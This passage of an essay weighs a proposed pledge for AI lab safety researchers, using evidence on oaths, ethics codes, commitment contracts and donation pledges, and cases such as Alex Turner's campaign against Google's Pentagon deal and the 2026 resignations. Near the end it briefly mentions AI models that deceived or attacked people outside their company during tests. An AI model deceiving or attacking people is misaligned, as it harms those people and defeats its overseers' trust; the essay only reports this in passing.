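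These limits matter less than they might seem, because the fourth item asks a signer to expose her theory of impact and ideas, not her data. She can describe an imaginary lab with a monitor like hers and made-up numbers, and a critic can still find a weak step in the argument. The critic can also give her questions to answer privately, such as how many false reports the monitor misses and who has asked for its flags. But the critic can't check her answers, so this works only if she is honest with herself. If she suspects something serious, METR recommends seeing a lawyer before disclosing it, and lists organisations that can help find one or pay the fees.

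A few outsiders may soon have much more access to the labs. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators embedded access to its systems, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Evaluators with such access could tell the researcher whether her monitor works. But they will be examining the company rather than her reasons for staying there. SB 53 also doesn't protect outside evaluation firms from retaliation.

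### Speaking in public

Confidentiality agreements restrict opinions much less than facts, so an employee who thinks the race to build superintelligence is a mistake can usually say so without revealing any secrets. Ishual and Bagiński argued in 2025 that lab staff who believe this and would prefer an international ban should say so publicly, even if they stay in their jobs. They reasoned that governments are unlikely to coordinate on a ban unless it is widely known that many insiders would welcome one. They thought silence also protects people who joined for the money or the fun and whose concern for safety is only talk.

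They also worried that small concessions would gradually change the people who join. They advised anyone considering such a job to have people whose judgement they trust argue against the decision as hard as they can. leogao's fourth item is similar, except that the criticism continues after the person joins.

leogao replied that he had already been "repeatedly loud and explicit" about the race. A Google DeepMind safety researcher was the most detailed opponent. He didn't think a ban was politically feasible, and he expected a public statement either to go unnoticed or to annoy people inside the lab whose cooperation he needed. Senior figures might come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers". He preferred to circulate a memo inside the company. He also guessed that employees who kept criticising the race in interviews would lose permission to give them, and that they could risk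 dismissal if they carried on against instructions.

One of those arguing with him, who did not work at a lab, found this alarming. This person argued that researchers should probably work elsewhere if their company stops them from repeating what many leading scientists say about the danger. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind agreed. At OpenAI they had felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when they hardly minded whether they left, and in hindsight they could often find nothing concrete to be afraid of. By contrast, the Anthropic employee who does capabilities work while favouring a moratorium reported saying such things regularly inside the company with little social penalty.

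Another participant, who broadly agreed with the DeepMind researcher, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause but now thought the call had been premature. This participant argued that calling for a pause too early could make later warnings less credible and use up political support that a later pause would need. Ishual and Bagiński's side replied that an expert can say coordination would be better than racing without demanding that it start today.

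The DeepMind researcher said he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees, out of thousands, called for everyone to stop. More than 1,200 have since signed "Pacing the Frontier", but it asks only for the means to slow down, so he may still be right about calls to stop. Its reception suggests that speaking publicly is much easier when the chief executive signs too.

The pledge doesn't require public statements, and I wouldn't add that requirement, because people find it hard to abandon a position they have defended in front of colleagues and strangers. In private, a signer can tell a critic about doubts they aren't ready to publish.

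### Choosing one's own critics

The fourth item has a loophole, because the signer picks the critics from people whose opinions on safety she already respects. A researcher who thinks lab safety work is valuable will tend to respect others who think so, and she could meet them every month for years without hearing a serious objection.

Suppose 37 percent of a lab's safety projects do more good than harm, as in the invented lab from the monitor example. A friendly critic approves 90 percent of the good projects and 80 percent of the bad ones. This critic's approval raises the chance that a project is good from 37 percent to only 40 percent. A tougher critic approves 70 percent of the good projects and 20 percent of the bad ones, so this critic's approval raises the chance to 67 percent. The friendly critic's rare objections are still worth hearing, since they lower the chance to about 23 percent.

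A signer might try to solve this by asking a friend to argue the other side. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey tested a similar idea in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers. Participants first chose between alternatives on their own, then joined groups of three in which either all members preferred the same alternative or one disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate, who argued against the group's preference regardless of their own view. Groups tend to look for information that supports what they already favour, and real disagreement prevented this better than a devil's advocate did.

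The experiment studied what information groups looked for, which is only part of judging well. The dissenters also belonged to the group making the decision, while an outside critic has no vote on what a signer does. Still, the experiment gives signers a reason to prefer a critic who really thinks the project is a mistake over a friend who agrees to argue that it is.

The pledge item should still require some respect for the critics, because a signer will ignore a critic she considers a fool. She could look for people she disagrees with but whose reasoning she respects, including at least one who thinks she should quit. She should choose them before she has a project to defend, and let the critic who thinks she should quit choose the next critic.

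## Whether written pledges change behaviour: evidence from other fields

A safety researcher could follow the pledge's terms without signing anything, much as leogao says he has done. Signing is only worthwhile if it changes something. One commenter on his proposal asked what that might be and listed four possible purposes: to counter the normalization of deviance, to show other people that the signer can be trusted, to make pressure inside the lab easier to resist, and to make sure that the signer does good by her own standards.

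The commenter thought the last purpose gave no reason to pledge unless it was combined with one of the others. If someone already wants to do what she judges best, promising to do it adds nothing. If the promise's wording ever conflicts with her judgement, keeping it will make her act worse by her own standards. A promise is useful when she expects her judgement or will to weaken, or when someone else has to rely on her.

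The pledge's other three purposes have different requirements. To notice that her standards are slipping, a signer needs a rule precise enough that she can tell when she has broken it, and an occasion to reread it. To earn trust, she has to make a public promise that others can check, because careless employees can sign an uncheckable promise as easily as careful ones. To hold out against a manager, she has to stand to lose something by giving in, such as money or the respect of people who would find out. leogao's draft doesn't ask for publicity or a penalty.

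### Reading a code

The weakest kind of written commitment is a text that someone else wrote and that people only have to keep in mind. One example is the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional association for computing. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Participants then chose between two actions, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations, most of them taken from questions programmers had posted online.

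The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 situations, for students or for professionals. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code would have written test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. A large effect should have shown up, but a modest one could easily go undetected in groups this small, and the comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered.

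Knowing about the real scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen case would have written the software, while 12 of the other 44 would have. Those 19 may have been more conscientious to begin with. Still, a pledge might guide signers better by describing a few safety projects that went wrong than by defining capabilities work.

A brief moral reminder probably does little to keep people honest, though for about a decade there also seemed to be good evidence that it worked. In an experiment published in 2008, participants solved number puzzles and reported their own scores, with a chance of being paid for each puzzle. When nobody could check, those who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77 puzzles on average, and those who had recalled ten books from school claimed 4.22. Policy recommendations for President Obama drew on the result.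 Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, using a procedure that the original researchers had approved. In the main analysis, of 4,674 people in 19 laboratories, the Ten Commandments group claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the other group. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, so the true effect is probably close to zero. Displaying the pledge above a desk as a reminder is therefore unlikely to change a signer's behaviour much.

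### Swearing an oath

Making a personal promise is a greater commitment than reading a code, and there is somewhat better evidence that it changes behaviour. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) reports seven online experiments with 7,566 people in Britain, the United States and Mexico. Participants could earn more by misreporting a private die roll or the result of a similar game, and some first had the chance to sign an honesty oath. The oath reduced the odds of dishonesty by 21 percent. If half of a group would lie without the oath, about 44 percent would lie with it.

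The oath had a weaker effect on people who were also committed to a partner, for example because they shared winnings. With both an oath and a partner, the figure was 0.95, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect. This is discouraging for the pledge, because a safety researcher has a team that depends on her and colleagues whose shares may rise if a launch goes well.

The wording of a pledge also affects whether it works. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* tested 21 oaths, proposed and selected by 44 experts, in a game where 21,506 British and American participants could evade tax for real money. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. The best one nearly halved evasion, according to a summary of the study. The other eleven had no clear effect even though experts had chosen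 them, so a pledge drafted in a forum comment could easily have no effect either.

An oath may also work better against some temptations than others. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports an experiment where dishonest messages fell from 56 to 41 percent when participants were offered a truth-telling oath, though chance could plausibly explain this overall drop (p = 0.07). The oath had much more effect on lies that helped the liar at the other person's expense than on lies that benefited both. A researcher who lets her monitor drift into product work may feel that she is helping everybody, so her case looks more like a lie that benefits both.

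All of these experiments tested honesty, and people generally know when they are lying. A signer who takes a harmful project may sincerely believe it is net positive, and a pledge can't make her feel guilty about harm she hasn't noticed.

The Dutch banker's oath is closer to leogao's second item, because it too relies on judgement. Since 2015, everyone who works in the Dutch financial sector has had to promise, among other things, to balance the interests of customers, shareholders, employees and society while making the customer's interests "central". In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* (Weitzel and Kirchler, 2021), 51 professional auditors posed as customers at 201 bank branches. They asked about borrowing €8,000 for a car and mentioned that they had €12,000 in savings and no particular plans for it. Since loans cost more in interest than savings earn, such a customer would normally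 do better to use the savings.

All the advisers had taken the banker's oath, yet 46.3 percent of them favoured the loan. The share was only 29.9 percent when the customer began by asking what the oath was for. Asking how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath, had no such effect.

The study can't show whether swearing the oath changed anyone's behaviour, because it had no unsworn advisers for comparison. It does suggest that reminding people of a promise they have already made can influence them. Some advisers may have thought a customer who knew about the oath was more likely to complain, but they had little to fear from the disciplinary body, which ruled on 21 cases in 2019 among roughly 87,000 bank employees.

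The outside critics could question a signer of leogao's pledge as the customer questioned the advisers. But the advisers heard the question minutes before giving their advice, while a critic might see the signer twice a year. It would be better if the signer asked a colleague to mention the pledge whenever she was about to accept a project.

The bankers also had to take their oath, and many seem to have resented it. *Swearing to be a Good Banker* reports a survey in which trust in the oath was low and bank employees in particular opposed it. leogao's pledge has the advantage of being voluntary.

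### Putting money at risk

A commitment device is a penalty that people arrange in advance for breaking their own resolutions. In theory, people who know they are likely to give in to temptation will want one. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested this on 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. A bank offered some of them, chosen at random, a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. At the end they took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity.

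Only 83 of the 781 smokers who received the offer signed up, and two-thirds of those failed the six-month test. Even so, smokers who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than a comparison group who did not receive it. At a surprise test after a year, when the contracts had ended and nobody had money at stake, the difference was between 3.4 and 5.7 points. Another group was offered cards with graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. Nearly all of them accepted the cards, but there was little evidence that the pictures helped anyone quit.

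The comparison included everyone who received the offer, whether or not they signed. This matters because 74 percent of the signers already expected to quit within six months, against 48 percent of those who declined. If the researchers had compared signers with everyone else, they would have credited the contract with quitting that was due to the signers' existing determination. Similarly, if signers of leogao's pledge behave better than their colleagues in a few years, the difference may partly reflect commitments they held before signing.

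The result is less solid than it looks. In the largest round of the trial, 515 smokers received the offer, and only nine signers passed the surprise test. Even if all nine quit because of the contract, they account for only 1.7 percentage points of the 3-point difference. The rest must be due to chance or to an effect of the offer on smokers who didn't sign. Karlan and Zinman also disclosed that Karlan was president of a company that offers commitment contracts online and that Zinman was on its advisory board.

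Still, the contract had three things that the pledge lacks: an objective test, a bank to administer it and a meaningful stake. By the end, the average signer had deposited about $11, roughly a fifth of a month's income and about the cost of six months of cigarettes. The people who failed had mostly stopped paying in by the halfway point, so they had less to lose. Weekly visits from a deposit collector also seemed to matter. Nearly 12 percent signed up when offered the visits, but only 4 percent did when they had to take later deposits to a branch.

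A safety researcher could make a similar contract by leaving money with a lawyer for a year and forfeiting it if she joined a team that trains models for release. Unlike a colleague who burns her income, she would get the money back if she kept her promise, and could live on it if the lab dismissed her. But the stake would have to be large. The promotion in the earlier example was worth $500,000 a year, so losing a few thousand dollars would hardly deter her. She would also need a referee, who might not be allowed to know what she was working on.

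### Keeping a promise for decades

Smokers had to hold out for six months, but leogao's pledge has no end date. The best figures on an open-ended pledge come from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members promise to give at least 10 percent of their income to highly effective charities for life. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, modelled the percentage of members who record any donation t years after pledging as:

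P(t) = 27.8 + 31.6 × 0.52^t

This gives 59 percent in the first year, 44 percent a year later and 29 percent after five years. Members don't have to record their donations, so some may give without the organisation knowing. The organisation surveyed members who had recorded nothing, then followed up with some who hadn't replied. The answers suggested that very few of them were giving, and that only about 40 percent of all members who had pledged before 2023 gave to highly effective charities that year.

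The other 60 percent had not necessarily abandoned the pledge, since most of those who answered the follow-up either had no income that year or said they intended to give later. Giving What We Can says it has no reliable estimate of how many members fulfil the pledge. Its *2025 Impact evaluation* found that members drop out faster than the organisation had thought, although those who stay give more over time.

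The pledge also did not cause all the giving done under it. Whitfield estimates from donor surveys that about a third of the money given under the pledge would not have been given without the organisation. This figure is rough because donors had to imagine what they would have done if they had never heard of the organisation. It also includes the effect of everything the organisation does for its members, not just getting them to sign.

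The 2025 evaluation found that members who begin with a temporary trial pledge and then take the full one are much more likely to keep giving. They may simply be the people who found that giving suited them, but a trial lets people find that out with little commitment. leogao could use this finding by letting a safety researcher sign for six months and then decide with a critic whether to renew. Someone who has signed for life can lapse without ever deciding to, but a researcher who chose not to renew would have to stop on a particular date and give a reason.

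People can also keep the exact terms of a pledge while doing little to serve its purpose. The Giving Pledge, which Bill Gates and Warren Buffett started in 2010, asks very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Of the $201 billion that its original signers have given, 79 percent went to private foundations, where the money can stay indefinitely, according to InvestmentNews' *Gates and Buffett's Giving Pledge is 15 years old*. A safety researcher could likewise refuse all capabilities work and still spend her career on projects that are called safety work but do little to make AI safer.

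### What the protein designers promised

In 2024 more than 150 biologists in Asia, Europe and North America signed ten commitments about their own use of AI. They work with models that design proteins, which could help produce medicines but also biological weapons. *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* summarises the commitments, which grew out of a meeting at the University of Washington. The signers promised to avoid research likely to enable harm, to evaluate the risks of their models, and to disclose the benefits and risks of their work. They also promised to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders rigorously for dangerous sequences, to review the field's capabilities at regular, secure meetings, and to report worrying research practices.

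This resembles leogao's pledge because scientists made promises about their own work and kept much of the judgement for themselves. The signers also do most of the checking, through the meetings and the duty to report one another. That is still more checking than leogao's pledge provides, because its signers have no duties to one another.

The promise about DNA is by far the easiest to verify. An auditor can see from a laboratory's invoices where it bought its DNA and find out whether the supplier screens its orders, but no document would settle whether a scientist had avoided research likely to enable harm. The summary describes the commitments as "long on general principles and relatively short on concrete actions". The signers also agreed to revise them "as needed", which is sensible in a fast-moving field, but an outsider checking compliance has to know which version was in force.

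AI safety work involves few purchases that reveal as much about a project as an order for DNA does. The closest equivalent is probably the computing power that a lab allocates to each project, but outsiders don't normally see those records.

### Whether anyone could detect a breach

The table scores each item of leogao's pledge by how likely an informed outsider is to detect a breach, from 0 (almost never) to 3 (nearly always). The scores are rough judgements. The last two columns list a suggested change to the wording and the score it might earn.

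| Item | What an outsider could see | Score | Possible change | New score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No capabilities work | A move to a product team, or a paper that improves a training method | 2 | List the teams and methods that are off limits | 2 |
| Only net-positive projects | A project that most experts think harmful, if it becomes public | 1 | Give a critic a dated note of the reasoning before starting | 2 |
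| Resist promotion and esteem | The promotion, but not the reason for it | 0 | Refuse any promotion out of safety work for two years | 3 |
| Stay in touch with outsiders | Each critic knows only about their own meetings | 1 | Name the critics and let them announce if the meetings stop | 3 |

As written, the pledge scores 4 points out of 12. Listing forbidden teams would settle some arguments over the first item but wouldn't reveal confidential work, so that item's score stays the same. A dated note would only partly improve the second item. It would prove that the signer had thought about the project, but not that she was right, and she would have to leave out anything the lab keeps secret. The third item scores lowest because it concerns a motive. Two researchers could accept the same promotion, one for the money and the other because she could do more good in the new job, and nobody else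 could tell which had broken the pledge.

The changes make the pledge cruder. A ban on leaving safety work would stop a researcher from taking a post in which she could veto a dangerous launch, even if everyone she trusts urged her to accept. Public notices that critics are still meeting a signer could also become a formality. These drawbacks are acceptable if the pledge is meant to win strangers' trust. Someone who mainly wants to notice her own drift can keep leogao's broader wording, because she knows far more about her projects and motives than any outsider.

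A manager also sees much more of the researcher's work than an outsider does. If the researcher tells her manager about the pledge when she joins, the manager will know which requests she is likely to refuse and may give that work to someone else. She would then face less pressure to do it, and giving in later would be more embarrassing. This could work without publicity outside the lab, but only if her manager doesn't hold the pledge against her.

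### Feeling licensed to behave worse

In the same discussion, somebody suggested that lab employees could offset the harm of capabilities work by donating to safety causes, and listed moral licensing among the effects to avoid. Moral licensing means treating one good deed as permission for a worse one. A signer might feel that signing had proved her integrity, and so examine her next project less carefully.

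The theory behind the Ten Commandments experiment suggests how this could happen. According to the theory, people cheat for profit, but only as far as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. In one study that Verschuere and colleagues cite, people who earned more for higher rolls of a die reported an average of 3.63, when honest reports would average 3.5 and the most they could have claimed was 6. If signing a pledge makes someone surer of her own good character, she may be able to excuse a little more cheating. But signing could equally raise the standard she holds herself to, and we can't tell from the theory which effect is stronger.

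Oaths reduced dishonesty on average in the experiments by Zickfeld and colleagues, which is evidence against a large licensing effect on the behaviour a promise names. But the researchers measured that behaviour soon after people signed. Licensing seems more likely to appear later and in behaviour the promise doesn't mention. For example, a signer who has turned down two capabilities projects may feel entitled to accept a doubtful project labelled as safety work, or to skip a meeting with her toughest critic.

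leogao's second item offers some protection, because it requires a fresh decision about every project. A signer who follows it can't use past refusals to justify the next project.

Her employer could also misuse the pledge. A lab with many signers could cite them as evidence of its good conscience without changing how it trains or releases models. Signers could make this harder by telling only their managers and critics about the pledge, but then they could not use it to earn the public's trust.

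## How such commitments have fared inside AI companies

leogao's pledge has no known signers, so nobody has yet kept it or broken it. The nearest evidence comes from people at AI companies who had set themselves similar limits, or had promised something in public, and then came under pressure at work. There are only a few such cases, and in most of them the main witness is also the main character.

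### Five years at OpenAI

leogao himself is the closest match. He says he has worked under "approximately these constraints" for all of his five years at OpenAI, and his published papers fit that claim fairly well. After the 2022 paper on reward overoptimization, he led one in 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for separating the activity inside a model into recognisable features. In 2025 he led another on models that have very few internal connections, which makes it easier to trace how they reach an answer. Such models cost far more to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability, so no lab would build them to win a race.

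A 2023 paper that leogao wrote with Collin Burns and others is harder to classify. They trained strong models on the answers of much weaker ones to simulate people supervising AI that outperforms them. One of their tasks was training reward models, and they looked for techniques that improved the strong model's results. A strict reader of the pledge's first item might call that improving RLHF. leogao could reply that they were studying a future supervision problem, but he would then be judging the work by its purpose, while his own examples of forbidden work depend on its effect.

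His claim doesn't cover his work before he joined. In 2020 he led the creation of the Pile, a large free collection of text for training language models, which counts as capabilities work by almost any definition.

leogao's record does establish that somebody can refuse a good deal of work and still keep a research job at a frontier lab for five years. It is weaker evidence that the rule made the difference, because a researcher who simply preferred studying models to improving them might have produced the same papers. Publications also reveal only the projects he accepted. The ones he turned down would be a better test, and for those there is only his word that he had many opportunities. Anyone who tried the same thing at OpenAI and lost their job after a year would be less likely to turn up in the discussion. As for the second item, he doesn't seem to have published an estimate of whether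 any of his projects was net positive.

He has at least not kept quiet to protect his position. In a comment included in akrolsmir's copy of "Pacing the Frontier", he describes the world as "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion".

### What Google and its staff had promised

One commenter on the proposal asked why anybody should expect many people to keep such a pledge. The commenter thought "the Turner affair" had shown how lightly people take pledges "of this precise form", and that when it matters they "make excuses and say nothing". Alex Turner, who posts as turntrout, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. He spent the first months of 2026 trying to stop Google from selling its AI to the Pentagon without firm limits, and resigned after Google did so.

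Three promises come up in his account, and different people made them.

| Year | Who promised | What they promised | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Google, on buying DeepMind | No military or intelligence use of DeepMind's technology, according to Demis Hassabis | Google now sells DeepMind's technology to militaries |
| 2018 | Google, in its AI principles | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | Google removed both bans in February 2025 |
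| 2018 | DeepMind and thousands of individuals | Not to take part in or support lethal autonomous weapons | Nobody has formally withdrawn it |

Google's purchase terms and AI principles were company promises, which managers could drop without any individual breaking their word. The commenter must therefore have meant mainly the pledge that individuals signed, the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Its signers call on governments to regulate such weapons and undertake, until governments do, to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of them. More than 2,400 individuals had signed when the institute announced the pledge (Fortune, 2018), and the total has since reached 5,218. Turner names five senior people at Google among the signers, including Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who was Google's chief scientist and helped lead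 its Gemini models.

It resembles leogao's pledge in that both are voluntary promises about one's own conduct, with no penalty for breaking them, and both depend on an undefined word ("support" in one, "capabilities" in the other).

### Turner's campaign

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its existing contract's limits on lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Turner expected Google to accept the Pentagon's demand unless somebody forced it to refuse.

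He thought Google would hardly notice if a hundred research engineers quit, but that it could not do without a few people who were hard to replace. He thought Dean might be enough by himself. He also distrusted large coalitions, because the company could offer their senior members retention bonuses and the rest would then lose confidence in one another. So he planned to rely on Dean alone. Several senior employees signalled that they would back Dean if he took a stand with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive.

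To show Dean that he had support, Turner posted his objections in a DeepMind discussion channel, where one message drew more than 125 heart reactions. He approached the people who had reacted, and about 250 employees soon signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the two limits. In March, 18 people from Google DeepMind signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Turner had recruited eight of them, and Dean signed too. According to a New York Times report that turntrout quotes, the brief added to some officials' worries that Google might later back out of a deal. Employees who took a personal risk by signing may therefore have delayed the agreement a little.

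Turner also spent his holidays writing 25 pages of contract terms that Google could offer instead. Under these terms, a human would have to control each use of force, and the AI could not turn bulk data into files on people who weren't already under investigation. A panel of seven senior staff, chosen by the chief scientist, would advise on contracts. Management could overrule the panel, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose when it did so. Turner wanted to make the panel hard to dissolve quietly because Google had quietly dropped its 2018 principles.

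Over lunch, Turner suggested that Dean lead the panel, but Dean didn't take up the idea. Turner also messaged Hassabis directly, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the document. They passed him to their own staff, and he never got a verdict. In late April, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed the contract at about the same time. Turner left on 9 June with no other job, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*.

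The protest continued for a while. In May, Fortune (2026) put the signatures on an open letter to management at around a thousand. One person interviewed said Google had made it harder to organise by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 employee protests that led it to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that DeepMind staff in Britain had voted to unionise. None of this is known to have changed the agreement.

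### Google's position

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026). According to reported extracts, the AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. Reuters could not verify the extracts, according to its story in The Jerusalem Post.

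Google says it is still committed to the principle behind those limits. It told staff that giving the government access to its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. Critics answer that the wording of the limits isn't legally binding, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Turner himself cites evidence in Google's favour, a Bloomberg report that the company left a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone swarms in February after an internal ethics review. Google officially blamed a lack of resources.

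Hassabis had already defended the removal of the 2018 bans, saying that the world had become more dangerous and that companies needed to work with democratic governments. He also said the principles hadn't changed, because their basis had always been that benefits must "substantially outweigh the risk of harm". He separately told his biographer that it isn't realistic to set bright lines years ahead, since people will probably draw them in the wrong places.

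Turner thinks this gets the purpose of a principle backwards. In his view, people commit themselves in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later, when the benefits seem to outweigh the harms. Leogao's pledge contains both kinds of rule. Refusing all capabilities work is a bright line, while taking only net-positive projects is much the same test that Hassabis described. Turner's objection applies equally to that second rule, because a signer under pressure can nearly always find enough benefits to justify a project.

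### Whether the signers broke their word

Turner argues that the executives who stayed had promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Yet, he says, they continued to build an advanced model for a company that was supplying it to a military that wants such weapons, under terms that gave the company no power to refuse a use. He thinks a signer in that position can honestly explain why staying is consistent with the pledge, say that they no longer hold to it, or quit. He considers it dishonest to stay on the list and say nothing.

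The executives have a reasonable defence. The pledge doesn't mention resigning, or what to do about an employer's contracts. Gemini is a general model, and no public evidence shows that it has controlled a weapon. Someone who makes it better at programming supports autonomous weapons only as loosely as someone who designs a better lorry engine supports an army. Turner replies that Google has signed away its chance to find out what the military does with the model, and that not knowing doesn't excuse anyone. This is a good answer to a signer who claims to be sure that their work has nothing to do with weapons, but it doesn't prove that staying breaches the pledge.

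The complaint about silence is better founded, though it fits some people more than others. Dean, for example, had publicly opposed both uses and signed the court brief. Turner guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because Turner thinks a threat would probably have produced at least some binding terms. But Google might not have believed the threat, or might have accepted the risk of losing him. Turner acknowledges that readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations and should weigh them accordingly.

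On 5 August Google announced that Dean was leaving with several colleagues to start a company in which Google will invest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Turner added a note to his essay crediting Dean with honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon. Dean's team said they were leaving for the fun and freedom of a startup, so his exit is poor evidence for either side.

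The commenter may also have meant some people outside Google. At a conference in Paris in February, Turner asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, to organise a statement supporting Anthropic. Russell told the audience that his association would probably poll its members, and a colleague encouraged people to join so they could take part. No poll or statement followed. Turner calls this a broken promise, though in the remarks he quotes, Russell said only that they would "try to get an online poll if we have time". Lack of time can't have been the whole reason, since Google didn't sign for another two months.

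The commenter's reading is fair as a warning but too sweeping as a finding. It rests on a handful of executives, whom Turner discusses because they stayed. A signer who quietly turned down a job at a weapons company in 2021 would have kept the pledge without anyone hearing of it. Still, these executives had signed a well-known pledge and had great influence and enough money to leave, and none of them publicly resigned when the deal came. The case also shows that outsiders can prove little when a pledge's central word is vague.

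Turner also argues that if people sign and then stay, everyone who negotiates with them learns that they won't act, and their later commitments lose value. This gives safety staff a reason not to sign leogao's pledge lightly. But leogao asks something easier of them than Turner asked of Dean. The weapons pledge required nothing in practice of most signers for nearly eight years, then seemed to require some of them to give up their jobs over someone else's decision. leogao's pledge would apply to every new project, and a signer could usually keep it by declining a task. Frequent small refusals may prepare signers for a large one, though they also create more chances to break the pledge.

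### A rule that held

René Mayrhofer, a Google director responsible for Android security, is the clearest example of someone acting on a rule he says he had already set himself. In a farewell note dated 18 May, he called himself a pacifist who had "long ago decided" not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. According to Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), he said the Pentagon agreement had made his resignation unavoidable.

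His rule was easier to apply than the weapons pledge because it concerned whom he worked for. He only needed to know that the Pentagon had become a customer for classified work, not what it was doing with Gemini. He also said that he would serve his notice until August but immediately stop any work on AI systems that the deal might cover. A signer of leogao's pledge would have to do something similar when a safety project turned into product work.

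Mayrhofer could be strict because he is a tenured professor in Austria and did not depend on his Google salary. He said he didn't blame colleagues who were less fortunate. The hard part for him was giving up the good he could still do for Android's security. His other reasons for leaving included Google's retreat from its climate goals and a fear that the military might use Google's AI to surveil Europeans.

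There is no dated copy of the rule, so we have only Mayrhofer's memory of when he made it. But in the version of *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* on his own website (Mayrhofer, 2026), he mentions signing the open letter against Pentagon contracts in 2018, which makes it unlikely that he invented the principle to justify leaving in 2026.

When Turner wrote his essay, he knew of nobody else who had left over the deal. By August, several employees had said publicly that they had left because of it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of OpenAI's robotics team, had also resigned in March on "principle" over her company's own Pentagon agreement, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). It is unclear whether any of them had decided beforehand what would make them leave.

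### The resignations of autumn 2026

Soon afterwards, three people left Anthropic and OpenAI, more because of the race to build superintelligence than because of any one contract. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, and Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 7 September. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

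Only Benton and Robinson held the kind of job that leogao's pledge is meant for. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so the pledge's first item would have ruled out his work from the start. He thinks OpenAI's staff don't grasp the stakes, while Anthropic's understand them well but believe they have to get there first because no rival would be as responsible. Nolan reports Coxon's conclusion that "neither company is acting responsibly".

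In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says he thinks competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. He would consider it a success just to keep AI progress at its present pace. But he doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI while outsiders can't see what is happening inside the companies. At METR he hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

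Neither Benton's essay nor the published reports about Coxon and Robinson mention a condition for leaving set in advance, though any of the three may have had a private one. Without a public condition, an outsider can't tell whether they left as soon as their employer crossed a line or long after the point at which they once would have left. If Benton had written when he joined that he would leave once his employer's models deceived or attacked people outside the company during a test, the incidents of summer 2026 would have met that condition, and his colleagues could have seen that he was keeping a promise.

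The same gap makes it hard to judge people who stay. Evan Hubinger, who managed Benton at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He still works there, and may well be right to if he does more good inside than he could elsewhere, but nobody can say what evidence would persuade him to leave.

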